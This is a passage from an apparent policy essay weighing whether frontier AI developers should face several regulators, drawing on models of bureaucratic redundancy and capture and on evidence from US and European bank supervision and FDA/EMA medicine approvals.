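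A second regulator may also make the first one work less. If each relies on the other and catches only 29% of faults, the two together catch about 50%, no more than one diligent regulator would. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a politician who chooses how many agencies to give the same task, and agencies that choose how much effort to make. In this model, several agencies can do worse than one because each relies on the others, as Gailmard's committees do with audits.

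Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) applied similar doubts to the extra guards at American nuclear plants after the attacks of September 2001. Guards may shirk because they count on their colleagues, one error may defeat several safeguards at once, and people who feel better protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of these three effects, including one error defeating several safeguards. But Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no benefit. Likewise, these arguments show that the number of regulators needs careful thought, but they don't rule out a benefit from adding more.

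### Who has to approve a model?

More regulators also raise more false alarms. *Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000) uses a model by Sah and Stiglitz to compare two ways of combining fallible decision-makers. Suppose a developer needs approval for each release, 90 of every 100 models are safe, and a regulator wrongly approves half of the unsafe models and wrongly rejects a tenth of the safe ones.

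| Approval needed from | Safe models released, out of 90 | Unsafe models released, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 81 | 5 |
| Both of two regulators | 73 | 2.5 |
| Either of two regulators | 89 | 7.5 |

Requiring a second approval stops 2.5 more unsafe models and about 8 more safe ones. It is worthwhile if the harm from releasing an unsafe model is more than about 3.2 times the benefit of releasing a safe one. The harm from an AI catastrophe could far exceed that threshold, and Aubert and Laffont conclude that double approval suits decisions that can threaten society, such as those on public health or security.

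Having several national regulators is different from requiring a double approval, however, because each regulator can only keep a model out of its own market. A developer can still release the model in any country whose government allows it. If the danger crosses borders, the world gets only the protection that the most permissive regulator provides. Extra regulators still help to find faults, provided that they share what they find or the developer responds by withdrawing the model everywhere.

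### Making regulators harder to capture

A company has captured a regulator when the regulator serves the company's interests instead of the public's. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) explains that officials know more about an industry than the politicians who oversee them, so a company can gain by persuading officials to keep quiet. An AI developer would benefit, for example, if officials kept its alarming test results from politicians.

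Suppose hiding such a result is worth $12 million to a developer, and its only regulator has a 50% chance of finding it. The developer would offer the regulator's officials up to $12 million in favours, such as well-paid future jobs. To get them to disclose the result, the government would have to pay them at least as much when they find it, which would cost at least $6 million on average.

Now suppose two regulators search separately. Silencing one is worth only $6 million to the developer, because the other has a 50% chance of exposing the result anyway. The government can therefore keep both honest with rewards of $6 million each. The average cost is still $6 million, but the chance that the result comes out rises from 50% to 75%.

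Laffont and Martimort (1999) reached a similar conclusion in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, using a fuller model in which dividing tasks and monitoring among self-interested regulators leaves each less room for harmful deals. They assume that regulators offer only "safe" deals, which the company would accept no matter what it privately knows about itself.

Aubert and Laffont say the argument's main weakness is that the regulators may collude with each other. In the example, the developer could then buy the silence of both for a total of $12 million, and the government would be back where it started. Giving regulators different information makes such a deal harder, since neither knows what the other has found. Asking them to supervise each other is risky, because they can easily trade favours.

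An industry with a few very large developers is especially likely to capture its regulators. *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) studies interest groups that pay a policymaker to pursue a reform and cannot get their money back if it fails. For a given total stake, a few similar groups have more influence than many dissimilar ones. Each group pays for its own influence but gets only part of the benefit, so groups hold back when there are many of them.

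That makes separation more valuable for AI than for an industry of a thousand small firms, but also harder to achieve. Tirole expects officials to care a great deal about their future careers, and the same few developers are obvious employers for AI experts at every regulator. State prosecutors and data protection lawyers have more career options outside AI, so the prospect of a job at a developer probably influences them less.

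### Keeping promises

A regulator sometimes needs to promise not to change its demands. Suppose our San Francisco company could spend $50 million on a safer training method that would save it $100 million in later safety costs. Once the method works, the regulator can see that safety costs less and may demand more until the saving is gone. If the company expects this, it will not invest.

Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, argues that governments have several regulators because their ability to commit to a deal is limited. Separating regulators immediately makes output less efficient and reduces what the company earns from its private information. The benefit comes later, because separate regulators find it harder to reopen a deal that a single regulator would be tempted to rewrite. Aubert and Laffont add that this benefit also disappears if the regulators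 collude.

Tirole objects that lasting promises also protect bad deals. If a captured government signs a generous long-term contract, an honest successor has to honour it, whereas short-term contracts let the successor put things right. Fast technical change is another reason to keep rules open to revision. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that some thresholds for regulating AI models missed reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run.

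The commitment argument also depends on who can change the terms. Martimort's regulators restrain each other, but each authority over a frontier developer can tighten its own rules alone. If each of five authorities independently had a 10% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 41%. If each were equally likely to relax its rules, the chance that all five would do so is one in 100,000. Having several AI regulators therefore makes it easier to promise the public that protection will last, but harder to promise a developer that demands will not grow.

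### Regulators with opposed missions

Tirole asked why governments give ministries conflicting goals instead of having each pursue the public interest. One answer is that a regulator who weighs everything can be too forgiving. When a public enterprise overspends on a project, the government can't recover the money, so it compares only the remaining costs with the benefits and often finishes the project. Managers who expect this have little reason to control costs. Tirole's solution is to leave a sympathetic ministry in charge while costs stay reasonable, and to hand control to a finance ministry, which cares mainly about money, if they rise too high.

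The same reasoning could apply after an AI incident. Suppose that keeping a model on the market would bring future benefits of 100 and future harm of 60. A regulator that counts all the benefits and harm keeps it on the market. A tougher one that counts only half of the benefits withdraws it, and society loses 40. A developer that knows the tougher regulator will take over after a serious incident has more reason to prevent such an incident.

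Tirole notes that this fails if a prime minister can overrule both ministries, or if the ministries can settle the matter between themselves without requiring anything from the company. A president who directs two federal agencies could undermine the arrangement in the same way, but has less control over a state attorney general. None of the three state frontier laws contains such a handover.

Tirole's other answer is that opposed regulators may find more evidence. Imagine one official who looks for reasons to make developers keep users' conversations and reasons to make them delete those conversations. The official gets credit only if the evidence leads to a clear decision. Each search finds strong evidence 60% of the time, so searching one side leads to a decision 60% of the time. Searching both sides does so only 48% of the time, because strong evidence on both sides cancels out. The official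 therefore stops after one search. A safety regulator and a privacy regulator, each responsible for one side, would each search their own side.

Such regulators may also hide evidence that hurts their own case, which may leave policy unchanged when it should change. Tirole assumes somebody weighs both cases and picks the best decision. In the dispute between the FTC and Colorado over altered outputs, courts can decide which government has the legal power, but not which policy is better.

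British water regulation shows that regulators can conflict even when their tasks are clearly divided. After privatisation in 1989, one regulator controlled prices and another handled the environment. According to Aubert and Laffont, the two often gave companies conflicting and unclear incentives to invest.

### Learning from different rules

Different governments can try different rules, and the others can copy what works. Tirole suggests that being able to compare governments is an advantage of federal systems, because it helps to expose incompetent or captured decision-makers.

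From the late 1980s, New Zealand relied on general competition law to govern its telephone companies, while Britain created a specialised telecoms regulator. Aubert and Laffont report that in New Zealand, negotiated agreements between the companies worked poorly and courts found it difficult to convict a firm of abusing its dominant position. New Zealand then began to return to more specific rules.

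Observers could learn from this because New Zealand's rules applied to New Zealand's network, and the results appeared within a few years. Aubert and Laffont warn that comparisons become much weaker when places differ in ways nobody can observe. Comparisons are also harder for frontier AI because if a developer follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, nobody can see what happens without them. Catastrophes are also too rare for counting them to show whether a rule works. If one state's rule cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, that state and a neighbour without the rule would both probably see none in ten years.

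States can still learn about procedures. If a company reports the same incident early to Illinois and later to California, officials could compare the two reports, but only if the states share them. The comparison could show what the early report left out and whether it arrived in time to be useful. Illinois's audits could also show whether an auditor finds problems that published documents do not reveal.

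Ball wants regulatory approaches to compete without leaving that competition to the states. Government would authorise several private bodies to oversee developers that opt in, and those developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. The proposal includes safeguards against overseers competing by being lenient. It would allow comparisons between approaches, but if each developer chose a single overseer, nobody else would check that overseer's work on the same model.

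### Insurance against a change of policy

A government may weaken a regulator, cut its budget or change its priorities. If each of three independent regulators had a 20% chance of becoming inactive, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8%.

American competition law has a precedent for overlapping regulators. Congress created the FTC in 1914 with a role close to the Justice Department's, officially because the department had too much work. Aubert and Laffont find this explanation incomplete, since a new bureau inside the department would have handled the extra work. They prefer the view that Congress wanted more control over enforcement after a disputed Supreme Court ruling. The FTC now offers less protection against a president's AI policy, because Trump's 2025 order gave it a role in his campaign against state AI laws.

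The states have provided more protection. Colorado replaced its 2024 law, but California, New York and Illinois kept theirs. However, one act of Congress could displace all three laws, so the 0.8% figure does not apply to them. The EU's AI Office would survive such an act, but it acts for Europeans.

Ting found that duplication helps politicians most when agencies' aims differ from theirs. It helps less if even one agency largely shares their aims, and politicians may not need it if they can take the task away from an agency that performs badly. So a legislature that trusts its regulator gains little from creating another, but voters who expect governments to change have more reason to want several.

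### How many are enough?

Suppose that catching a fault prevents harm worth $100 million and that each regulator costs $10 million, including the developer's costs. If each regulator uses separate evidence, a second one raises the chance of catching the fault by 25 percentage points, which is worth $25 million. A third is worth $12.5 million and a fourth only about $6 million, so three is best. If they all read the same report, the second is worth only about $8 million, so one regulator is enough.

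Adding regulators raises costs in practice. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues found that contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships faced higher compliance costs where bureaucracies overlapped more. Ball notes that frontier AI is relatively easy to track under the law because so few firms build it, so a second regulator would have few companies to watch. Skilled staff are harder to find. Aubert and Laffont advise countries short of expertise to start with centralised regulation and divide it later, as they train more people. If too few people can test frontier models to staff two good teams, a second regulator has to rely on the first one's findings. It then adds little to detection, although it can still act on those findings if the first regulator refuses to.

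## What does banking show?

American banks offer a test of whether a second regulator helps, because two supervisors take turns examining thousands of them and grade them on the same scale. Every commercial bank needs a charter, or licence, from either a state or the federal government. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, charters and supervises national banks. A state bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System or, if not, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. Examiners read loan files, meet the managers and rate the bank from 1 (no concern) to 5 (needs immediate attention). A bad rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums, brings more frequent examinations and can block a merger.

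### Two examiners for the same bank

A simple comparison of state and federal ratings would be misleading, because a bank may have picked its supervisor hoping for leniency. The Riegle Act of 1994 made a fairer comparison possible by letting federal agencies accept a state's examination in place of their own. This is an example of substituted compliance, in which meeting one regulator's requirement counts as meeting another's. Since then, state and federal examiners have alternated at most healthy state banks every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller ones. Which examiner comes next depends on the schedule, not on the bank's condition.

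*Inconsistent Regulators* uses this rotation to compare the ratings that both kinds of examiner gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010 (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014). If both had applied the rules in the same way, each would have made about half of the rating changes.

| Change in rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
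|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners were about 1.6 times as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. At banks examined alternately by a state regulator and the Federal Reserve, the ratio was 2.7. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion. On average, a bank's rating worsened after a federal examination and partly recovered after a state one.

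Banks also held more capital, reported more overdue loans and earned lower profits after a federal examination. The extra overdue loans were probably ones that banks had been slow to admit. Each additional quarter under a federal agency moved these measures by only 3% to 5% of a bank's usual variation, and lending grew as fast as before. Some banks began adjusting their profits and bad-loan figures in the six months before federal examiners were due. That preparation makes the two sides' ratings look more alike, so the true gap between them is probably larger than the measured one.

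The state examiners' leniency may have done harm. In states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% larger. Banks in states with large gaps were also slower to repay the government's rescue money after the 2008 crisis. Among individual banks, a gap one standard deviation larger raised the chance of later becoming a "problem bank" by 40%.

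The last result is weaker than it looks because a problem bank is one that examiners rate 4 or 5, so tough federal examiners help create the outcome that their toughness predicts. Bank failure rates do not have this flaw, but a weak local economy could cause both failures and leniency. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their figures on failures do not prove cause and effect.

### Why were the states more lenient?

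Agarwal and colleagues tested whether state regulators protected the local economy, lacked resources or were too close to the banks. The table shows how much the gap between federal and state ratings grew when each factor changed by one standard deviation.

| Change | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% |
| Larger bank | About 30% |
| Fewer state examiners who later found jobs in finance | About 25% |
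| Slower growth in local house prices | About 20% |
| Less state spending on training examiners | About 10% |

The local economy mattered most, so state regulators were most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference, but their training and experience did. Measures of corruption in state government did not explain the gap.

Agarwal and colleagues also reject the "revolving door", the idea that examiners go easy on banks that might hire them, because examiners in lenient states moved into finance less often. This does not settle the question, because they use the same job moves to measure examiners' skill. Skilled examiners may be both stricter and easier to hire, so the test could miss some who did favour a future employer.

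Before the Riegle Act, both supervisors examined many state banks in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that changed to alternating examinations with similar national banks and savings banks, from two years before the change to two years after. The alternating banks got better ratings, spent slightly less on overheads, held a little less capital and reported fewer bad loans. They now had to satisfy the stricter examiner only every other time instead of every time.

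This result supports having a second regulator, provided that both carry out a review each time. If New York and Illinois instead took turns reviewing a developer's safety framework to reduce duplication, the developer would save some paperwork but face the stricter office only half the time.

### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors objected to an early draft of the study, arguing that the two sides were less separate than the draft assumed (CSBS 2012). It said they share information, often send examiners on the same visits and decide most ratings together. It added that regulators can change a rating between examinations, and often did so during the financial crisis.

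These objections fairly describe how examinations work, but they do not explain the gap. Cooperation should make state and federal ratings more alike, so a systematic difference that persists despite it is more striking.

CSBS's other main point was that a harsher rating is not necessarily correct. State examiners know local conditions, and a bank with weak controls may recover without a downgrade. The ratings alone cannot show which examiners were right, so the evidence on failures matters despite its limits. CSBS also pointed out that the largest banks, which needed the biggest rescues, were under federal supervision, and that no regulator had ever classed any of them as a problem bank.

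In the 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues partly blamed capture by the industry, an explanation that CSBS called insulting and unsupported. The later version replaces that explanation with local economic concerns and limited resources.

### Banks that change supervisor

A bank can replace its whole set of supervisors by switching between a state and a national charter. This is regulator shopping if the aim is more lenient treatment. Supervisors have a reason to be lenient, because most of them are funded by fees from the banks they oversee. When Chase Manhattan moved to a state charter in 1995, the OCC lost 2% of its budget. When the bank's successor moved back to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

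Those figures come from *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen 2005), which nevertheless found no race to the bottom. Rosen counted 2,298 changes of federal regulator between 1977 and 2003, and set aside those that followed mergers. Banks generally earned the same or higher returns after a change, and their risk of failure did not rise. An earlier paper, *Is Three a Crowd* (Rosen 2003), found signs that switching lets banks escape examiners who want a "quiet life" and resist any change that would make their work harder.

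In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, Rezende (2014) found that about a third of national banks rated 3 got a better rating at their next examination if they kept their charter, compared with about two thirds of those that switched. Safer banks may be the ones that manage to switch, so Rezende isolated the effect of switching by using differences in supervisors' fees, which make switching more attractive for reasons unrelated to a bank's health. Switching still improved ratings in both directions. If one set of supervisors were just more lenient, only moves towards it should have helped, so the pattern suggests that supervisors give newcomers generous ratings.

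Rezende also found that banks that had switched failed more often than other banks with the same rating. This can be true even if Rosen is right that switching does not make banks riskier, because supervisors may give better ratings to risky banks that switch. Suppose that 100 banks switch and 100 stay, and that each group has 80 safe banks, of which 1% fail, and 20 risky ones, of which 10% fail. On average, 2.8 banks fail in each group. Now suppose that supervisors give good ratings to all the safe banks and to half of the risky ones that switched, but to none of the risky ones that stayed. Among banks with good ratings, 2% of those that switched fail, compared with 1% of those that stayed.

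Hidden risk matters because a good rating delays corrective action. Colonial Bank took a national charter in 2003, returned to state supervision in 2008 while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, and failed in 2009.

Switching continues, mostly among small banks. Law professor Arthur Wilmarth, quoted by the Richmond Fed, says small banks like state regulators' "closer proximity and more customized treatment". *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy* (Alix, March 2026) reports a banking lawyer's view that more banks were considering a change as they planned for growth under lighter regulation.

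### Washington Mutual

A second regulator helps little if the first can shut it out. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks. The FDIC insured its deposits and had a backup role.

The OTS allowed the bank to make tens of billions of dollars of risky mortgages a year. In 2006 it also limited the number of FDIC staff on site, denied them data and refused to let them join an examination, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Desilver's *Turf war distracted regulators* reported that for four months the OTS would not give the FDIC a desk in the office where examiners were tracking the bank.

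An agreement between the agencies on when the FDIC could use its backup powers made the problem worse. American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* reported that government inspectors concluded the agreement did not give the FDIC the information it needed to judge the risk to the insurance fund. Washington Mutual's fees also made up a significant part of the OTS's budget, which gave the OTS a reason to keep the bank content.

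In the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*, John Reich, who had led the OTS, blamed WaMu's failure on customers who withdrew $16.4 billion during the wider panic. Nobody can show that an FDIC examination in 2006 would have saved the bank, but the FDIC lost the chance to press for changes two years before the run.

The FDIC case shows that a backup regulator needs its own right to see the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute lacked that right in September 2026, when the White House asked developers not to give it their new models first. The case is not an example of free-riding, since the FDIC wanted to do the work, and it is weak evidence about state leniency because both agencies were federal, as CSBS complained.

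### Europe moves its largest banks to one supervisor

Unlike the United States, the euro area put one authority in charge of its largest banks. Until 2014, each country supervised its own banks. In November of that year, the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of about 130 of them, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets. Smaller banks stayed with national supervisors, under the same rules.

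*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) covers 43 German banks, 29 of which moved to ECB supervision. All of the banks used their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. That estimate helps determine the loan's risk weight, the share of the loan that counts towards the bank's capital requirement. If a €100 million loan has a risk weight of 50% and the required capital ratio is 10.5%, the bank needs €5.25 million of capital. Supervisors check the models and can demand higher estimates.

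Many German companies borrow from several banks at once, so Haselmann and colleagues could compare how banks under different supervisors judged the same borrower at the same time. After the move, risk weights at ECB-supervised banks rose by 7.1 percentage points compared with those at the other banks. On the €100 million loan, that would raise the capital needed to about €6 million. Loan losses did not change in the same way, which points to stricter supervision rather than riskier lending.

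Under German supervision, large banks had reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than small banks did for the same borrowers, although they lost slightly more on those loans. The difference disappeared after the ECB took over. German supervisors had not been more lenient with troubled banks than with healthy ones, so Haselmann and colleagues suspect that large banks' influence mattered more than worry about the local economy. This is nearly the reverse of the American finding, so local regulators may be lenient for different reasons.

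The banks that moved were much larger, which could distort the comparison. Haselmann and colleagues therefore also compared banks of similar size and complexity whose ECB teams had different shares of German staff, and found that teams with a smaller share of Germans were stricter.

Central supervision had two drawbacks. First, the ECB seems to have known less about each bank. On a scale where 0 means that a model ranks borrowers no better than chance and 1 means that it ranks them perfectly, models at banks that stayed with German supervisors improved from 0.52 to 0.58, while those at the larger ECB-supervised banks fell from 0.63 to 0.61. The fall is small, but the ECB-supervised banks' estimates for different borrowers also became more alike, as if the ECB had asked for higher estimates without knowing which borrowers warranted them. Similarly, *Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi,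 Chae and colleagues, 2026) found that the further US examiners were from a bank, the closer their ratings came to what public data alone would predict.

Second, some of the risk moved to smaller banks. ECB-supervised banks cut their lending to a given company by about 10% relative to the other banks, and cut more for risky borrowers. Smaller banks took on some of that lending, along with almost all of the risky corporate bonds. Companies that had relied on ECB-supervised banks ended up with lower sales and fewer employees.

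Wider studies are more favourable to the ECB. *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision* covers 746 European banks from 2011 to 2018 and concludes that those under the ECB reduced their credit risk more than the others. They could have done so by passing the risk on, so this does not show that the whole system became safer. Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer (2026), in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*, used euro-area data up to 2021 and found steadier loan growth at ECB-supervised banks and positive spillovers to banks outside its direct supervision. The spillovers are hard to reconcile with the German evidence, but Haselmann and colleagues' data stop in 2017, and the smaller banks may have adapted since.

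### When the centre decides and local supervisors inspect

The ECB still relies on national supervisors for much of its information. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models this arrangement. A central supervisor decides when to intervene in a bank, but only a local supervisor can inspect it, and inspection takes resources. The central supervisor is stricter than the local one, perhaps because it cares more about damage that spreads across borders.

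The local supervisor's effort depends on what it expects to gain from the interventions that follow. Stricter central standards change this in two ways:

- Some banks that met the local standard find the new one too demanding. They give up on complying, take the risks they prefer and hope that nobody notices. The local supervisor wants to catch them, so it inspects more.
- Other banks fall between the two standards. The local supervisor thinks they are safe enough, but if it inspects them, the centre will intervene. It would rather not know, so it inspects less.

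Suppose the local supervisor gains 4 from each intervention it wants. For each one it doesn't want, it loses 1 if the centre is slightly stricter than it is, and 3 if the centre is much stricter.

| | Banks it wants to catch | Banks it would leave alone | Total gain from inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local supervisor decides | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Slightly stricter centre decides | 13 | 2 | 50 |
| Much stricter centre decides | 15 | 12 | 24 |

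In the model, effort is proportional to the total gain, so it rises by a quarter under the slightly stricter centre and falls by 40% under the much stricter one. Carletti and colleagues conclude that when the two supervisors disagree enough, tougher standards can lead banks to take more risk. They note that the ECB can protect itself by taking direct control of any bank, or by sending inspection teams from several countries.

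The EU's AI Office is less exposed to this problem because it can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself. It would become more exposed if it had too few staff and so relied on national authorities that wanted to protect a local company.

### How AI developers differ from banks

Unlike a bank, a frontier developer cannot change regulators by switching charters. New York and Illinois will charge developers fees, as bank supervisors do, but a developer cannot pay another state instead and keep selling in the first. Rezende's evidence applies better where developers can choose who checks them, as with the outside evaluators they hire or the private overseers that Ball proposes.

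AI regulators also do not rate the same model on a common scale, and the state frontier laws do not require them to. Agarwal and colleagues could measure leniency because state and federal examiners rated the same bank on the same five-point scale. If one state's office accepted weak safety frameworks and another's did not, outsiders would have no scores to compare, and neither office would feel pressure to explain the difference.

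In both banking studies, the more distant authority was stricter. American AI policy in 2026 does not follow that pattern, since California, New York and Illinois have binding frontier laws and the federal government has tried to restrain state regulation. The American bank study suggests looking at who loses from strict regulation. California has the most to lose if its AI companies shrink, so it may enforce its law less strictly in a downturn, as state bank supervisors did. Illinois has fewer developers to protect. The federal government may also hesitate to be strict if it sees AI as a contest with China.

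The German shift of risky loans to smaller banks may also have a counterpart in AI. The heaviest duties in the state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a customer whom a large developer turns away as too dangerous could go to a smaller one. Banks under the lighter supervisor still had to follow the same capital rules, but a developer below the thresholds may have no comparable duty.

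## What does the regulation of medicines show?

A drug company needs permission to sell a new medicine in almost every country, and the authorities do not have to agree. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the medicine and the European Commission issues the approval. Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and many other countries have their own agencies. Because many authorities judge the same product, medicines are a closer comparison to frontier AI models than banks are.

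### One set of trials for many agencies

A company tests a new medicine in the laboratory and in animals, and then in people. In early trials, it looks for a safe dose and the first signs of benefit. In later trials, it usually compares the medicine with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company sends the results to each agency, whose staff judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

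Companies once had to generate different data for different countries. In April 1990, regulators and drug industry groups from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes technical guidelines that its member regulators are expected to adopt. ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) lists 67 of them. Four steps mattered most for reusing evidence:

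- A medical dictionary, adopted in 1994, gave regulators the same terms for side effects.
- A 1996 guideline set out how to run, monitor and document a trial, so that an agency could trust a trial that it had not supervised.
- The Common Technical Document of 2000 gave applications a common format.
- A 2017 guideline explained how to design one trial across several regions so that each region's regulator could accept it.

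ICH does not approve medicines, and its members can still reach different decisions on the same data. Industry experts help draft the guidelines, which gives companies a chance to weaken them. Regulators have had the final say since 2012, and only they vote on adoption. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) reports that by June 2026 ICH had 25 members and 43 observers and was still extending its trial guideline to cover newer designs and data sources.

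### How often do the FDA and the EMA agree?

Officials from the two agencies, led by Kashoki, examined 107 applications for new medicines that both agencies decided between 2014 and 2016. The agencies made the same first decision on 91% of them. Agreement rose to 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for a second look. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that only two drugs ended with different outcomes, both approved by the EMA.

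According to the EMA, the agencies disagreed most often because they drew different conclusions about whether a medicine worked, and next most often because they had seen different data. Companies usually applied to the FDA first, so the EMA often had extra trials or longer follow-up. In those cases, it was more likely than the FDA to grant a standard approval or a broader use.

The 91% figure is less impressive than it looks, because both agencies approve most applications. If each approved nine in ten at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. The sample was also small, covered only three years and, according to Paquet's summary for lawyers, left out important categories of biological medicines.

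Companies also choose where to apply, so later studies with wider samples show larger gaps. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) counted all new drugs that either agency approved over 11 years. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) followed American approvals of orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, and counted each approved use separately. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) studied cancer drugs that the FDA approved first, on early evidence. Kadam reported on generic copies of existing drugs for which the same company had applied to both agencies.

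| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kadam | Generic drugs, 2017–2020 | Same outcome for 95% |
| Lau and Seifert | New drugs, 2013–2023 | 347 approved by both, 185 by the FDA only, 42 by the EMA only |
| Ding and colleagues | 814 FDA orphan approvals, 2011–2023 | 67% also authorised in the EU |
| Kim and colleagues | 36 early FDA cancer approvals, 2019–2023 | 28 approved in the EU, 20 in Australia, 15 in Japan |

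European refusals account for little of the gap for orphan drugs. Of the 271 American approvals without a European counterpart, the EMA had refused only nine. Ding and colleagues excluded these, the withdrawn and suspended cases, and those that Europe approved later. They concluded that companies had probably never submitted the remaining 202 (75%) in Europe for the same use. They suspect weak commercial prospects there more than regulatory barriers. Comparing only approvals can therefore make a company's decision to stay out of a market look like a disagreement between regulators.

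Kim and colleagues' sample comes closer to showing how agencies read the same evidence, because the other agencies mostly relied on the same trials as the FDA and the same main measure of benefit. But the EMA often used later results than the FDA, by a median of 136 days, or approved the drug for a broader group of patients. Japan approved 14 of its 15 drugs through its standard route and examined Japanese patients' results separately.

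Medicines agencies that rely on the same trials can all miss a flaw in those trials, just as AI regulators can all miss a flaw in an evaluator's report they share. The agencies are independent mainly in how they interpret the results and how much uncertainty they accept.

### Two drugs that divided the agencies

Ataluren, which PTC Therapeutics sold in Europe as Translarna, was one of the two drugs on which the FDA and the EMA never agreed. It was meant to treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that gradually destroys the muscles and has few treatments. In some patients, a "nonsense" mutation makes cells stop building a protein that muscles need before it is complete. Ataluren was supposed to help cells read past the mutation.

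In an early trial, patients on ataluren did better than those on placebo in a six-minute walking test, but the difference was not statistically significant. The EU approved the drug in July 2014 on condition that its maker, PTC, ran further trials. The FDA declined to review PTC's application in 2016, calling it incomplete, and rejected the drug about a year and a half later. It asked for at least one more trial, according to Fierce Pharma's *PTC shuts down FDA approval bid for troubled Duchenne med Translarna*.

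The first trial after the European approval failed, but it suggested that patients whose walking was already declining might benefit. PTC then ran a second trial with 360 patients, 185 of whom were in that group. After about 18 months, the distance these patients could walk had fallen by 82 metres on ataluren and 90 metres on placebo. EMA's *Translarna* gives a p-value of 0.36, so a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a third of the time if the drug did nothing. PTC also compared patients in two registries. The treated patients kept the ability to walk for longer, but the EMA's experts found the two groups too different for a firm conclusion.

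The EMA first recommended ending the approval in September 2023. PTC asked for re-examinations and the Commission asked the EMA to look again, so the approval lasted until 28 March 2025, more than ten years after it began. PTC Therapeutics (2025) reported that individual EU countries could still allow access after that date, and Duchenne UK, a charity, reported that the drug remained approved in Britain. PTC withdrew its last American application in early 2026, after the FDA told the company that the data were unlikely to be enough.

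The agencies disagreed about Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS. Canada approved it conditionally in June 2022 and the FDA approved it fully that September, as Citeline's *Bad News For Amylyx As EMA Upholds Rejection Of ALS Drug Albrioza* reported. The EMA refused to approve it in 2023 and upheld the refusal that October. Alzforum's *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS* reports that the drug did not slow the disease in a year-long trial of 664 patients, and that its maker, Amylyx, withdrew it in April 2024.

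In both cases, the agency that refused turned out to be right, and each agency was the lenient one once. This is evidence that a second opinion has value, although two cases chosen because the agencies disagreed cannot show how often it helps. A refusal also protects only the refusing agency's own patients. The FDA's rejection of ataluren did not protect European families, who were using a drug that probably did not work.

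Early approval can still be reasonable when patients have few alternatives. The ALS Association, a patient group, stands by its campaign for Relyvrio's early approval because the first trial was promising. If ataluren had worked, American boys would have lost a decade of treatment. European regulators learned whether ataluren worked by making its approval conditional on new trials, but it stayed on the market while PTC ran a second trial and then contested the EMA's recommendation.

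### Choosing which country assesses first

A company can bring a medicine to the EU market by more than one route. Under the central procedure, one application to the EMA leads to one Commission decision for the whole EU. The law requires this route for most biotechnology medicines, orphan drugs and new substances for diseases such as cancer and HIV.

Many other medicines, especially generics, go through national agencies. Under mutual recognition, a company gets approval in one country, which becomes the reference state, and then asks other countries to accept that state's assessment. They have 90 days to do so and can object only if they see a potential serious risk to public health. If the countries cannot settle an objection among themselves, the EMA's committee gives an opinion and the Commission makes a binding decision. A company without any approval can use the decentralised procedure,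 in which it applies to several countries at once and picks one to lead the assessment.

The binding decision is important because under an earlier European scheme, which lacked one, countries objected to almost every application. The present system began in 1995.

A company's choice of reference state resembles a bank's choice of charter. National agencies earn fees when they lead assessments, so they have a reason to attract applicants. In *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000), Abraham and Lewis reported from interviews that agencies competed for this work, chiefly by reviewing faster. Fast reviews can be careless, but competing on speed does not prove that agencies also competed by being lenient. Mutual recognition is meant to avoid a second full assessment, so it rarely produces the kind of paired judgements that revealed leniency in American banking.

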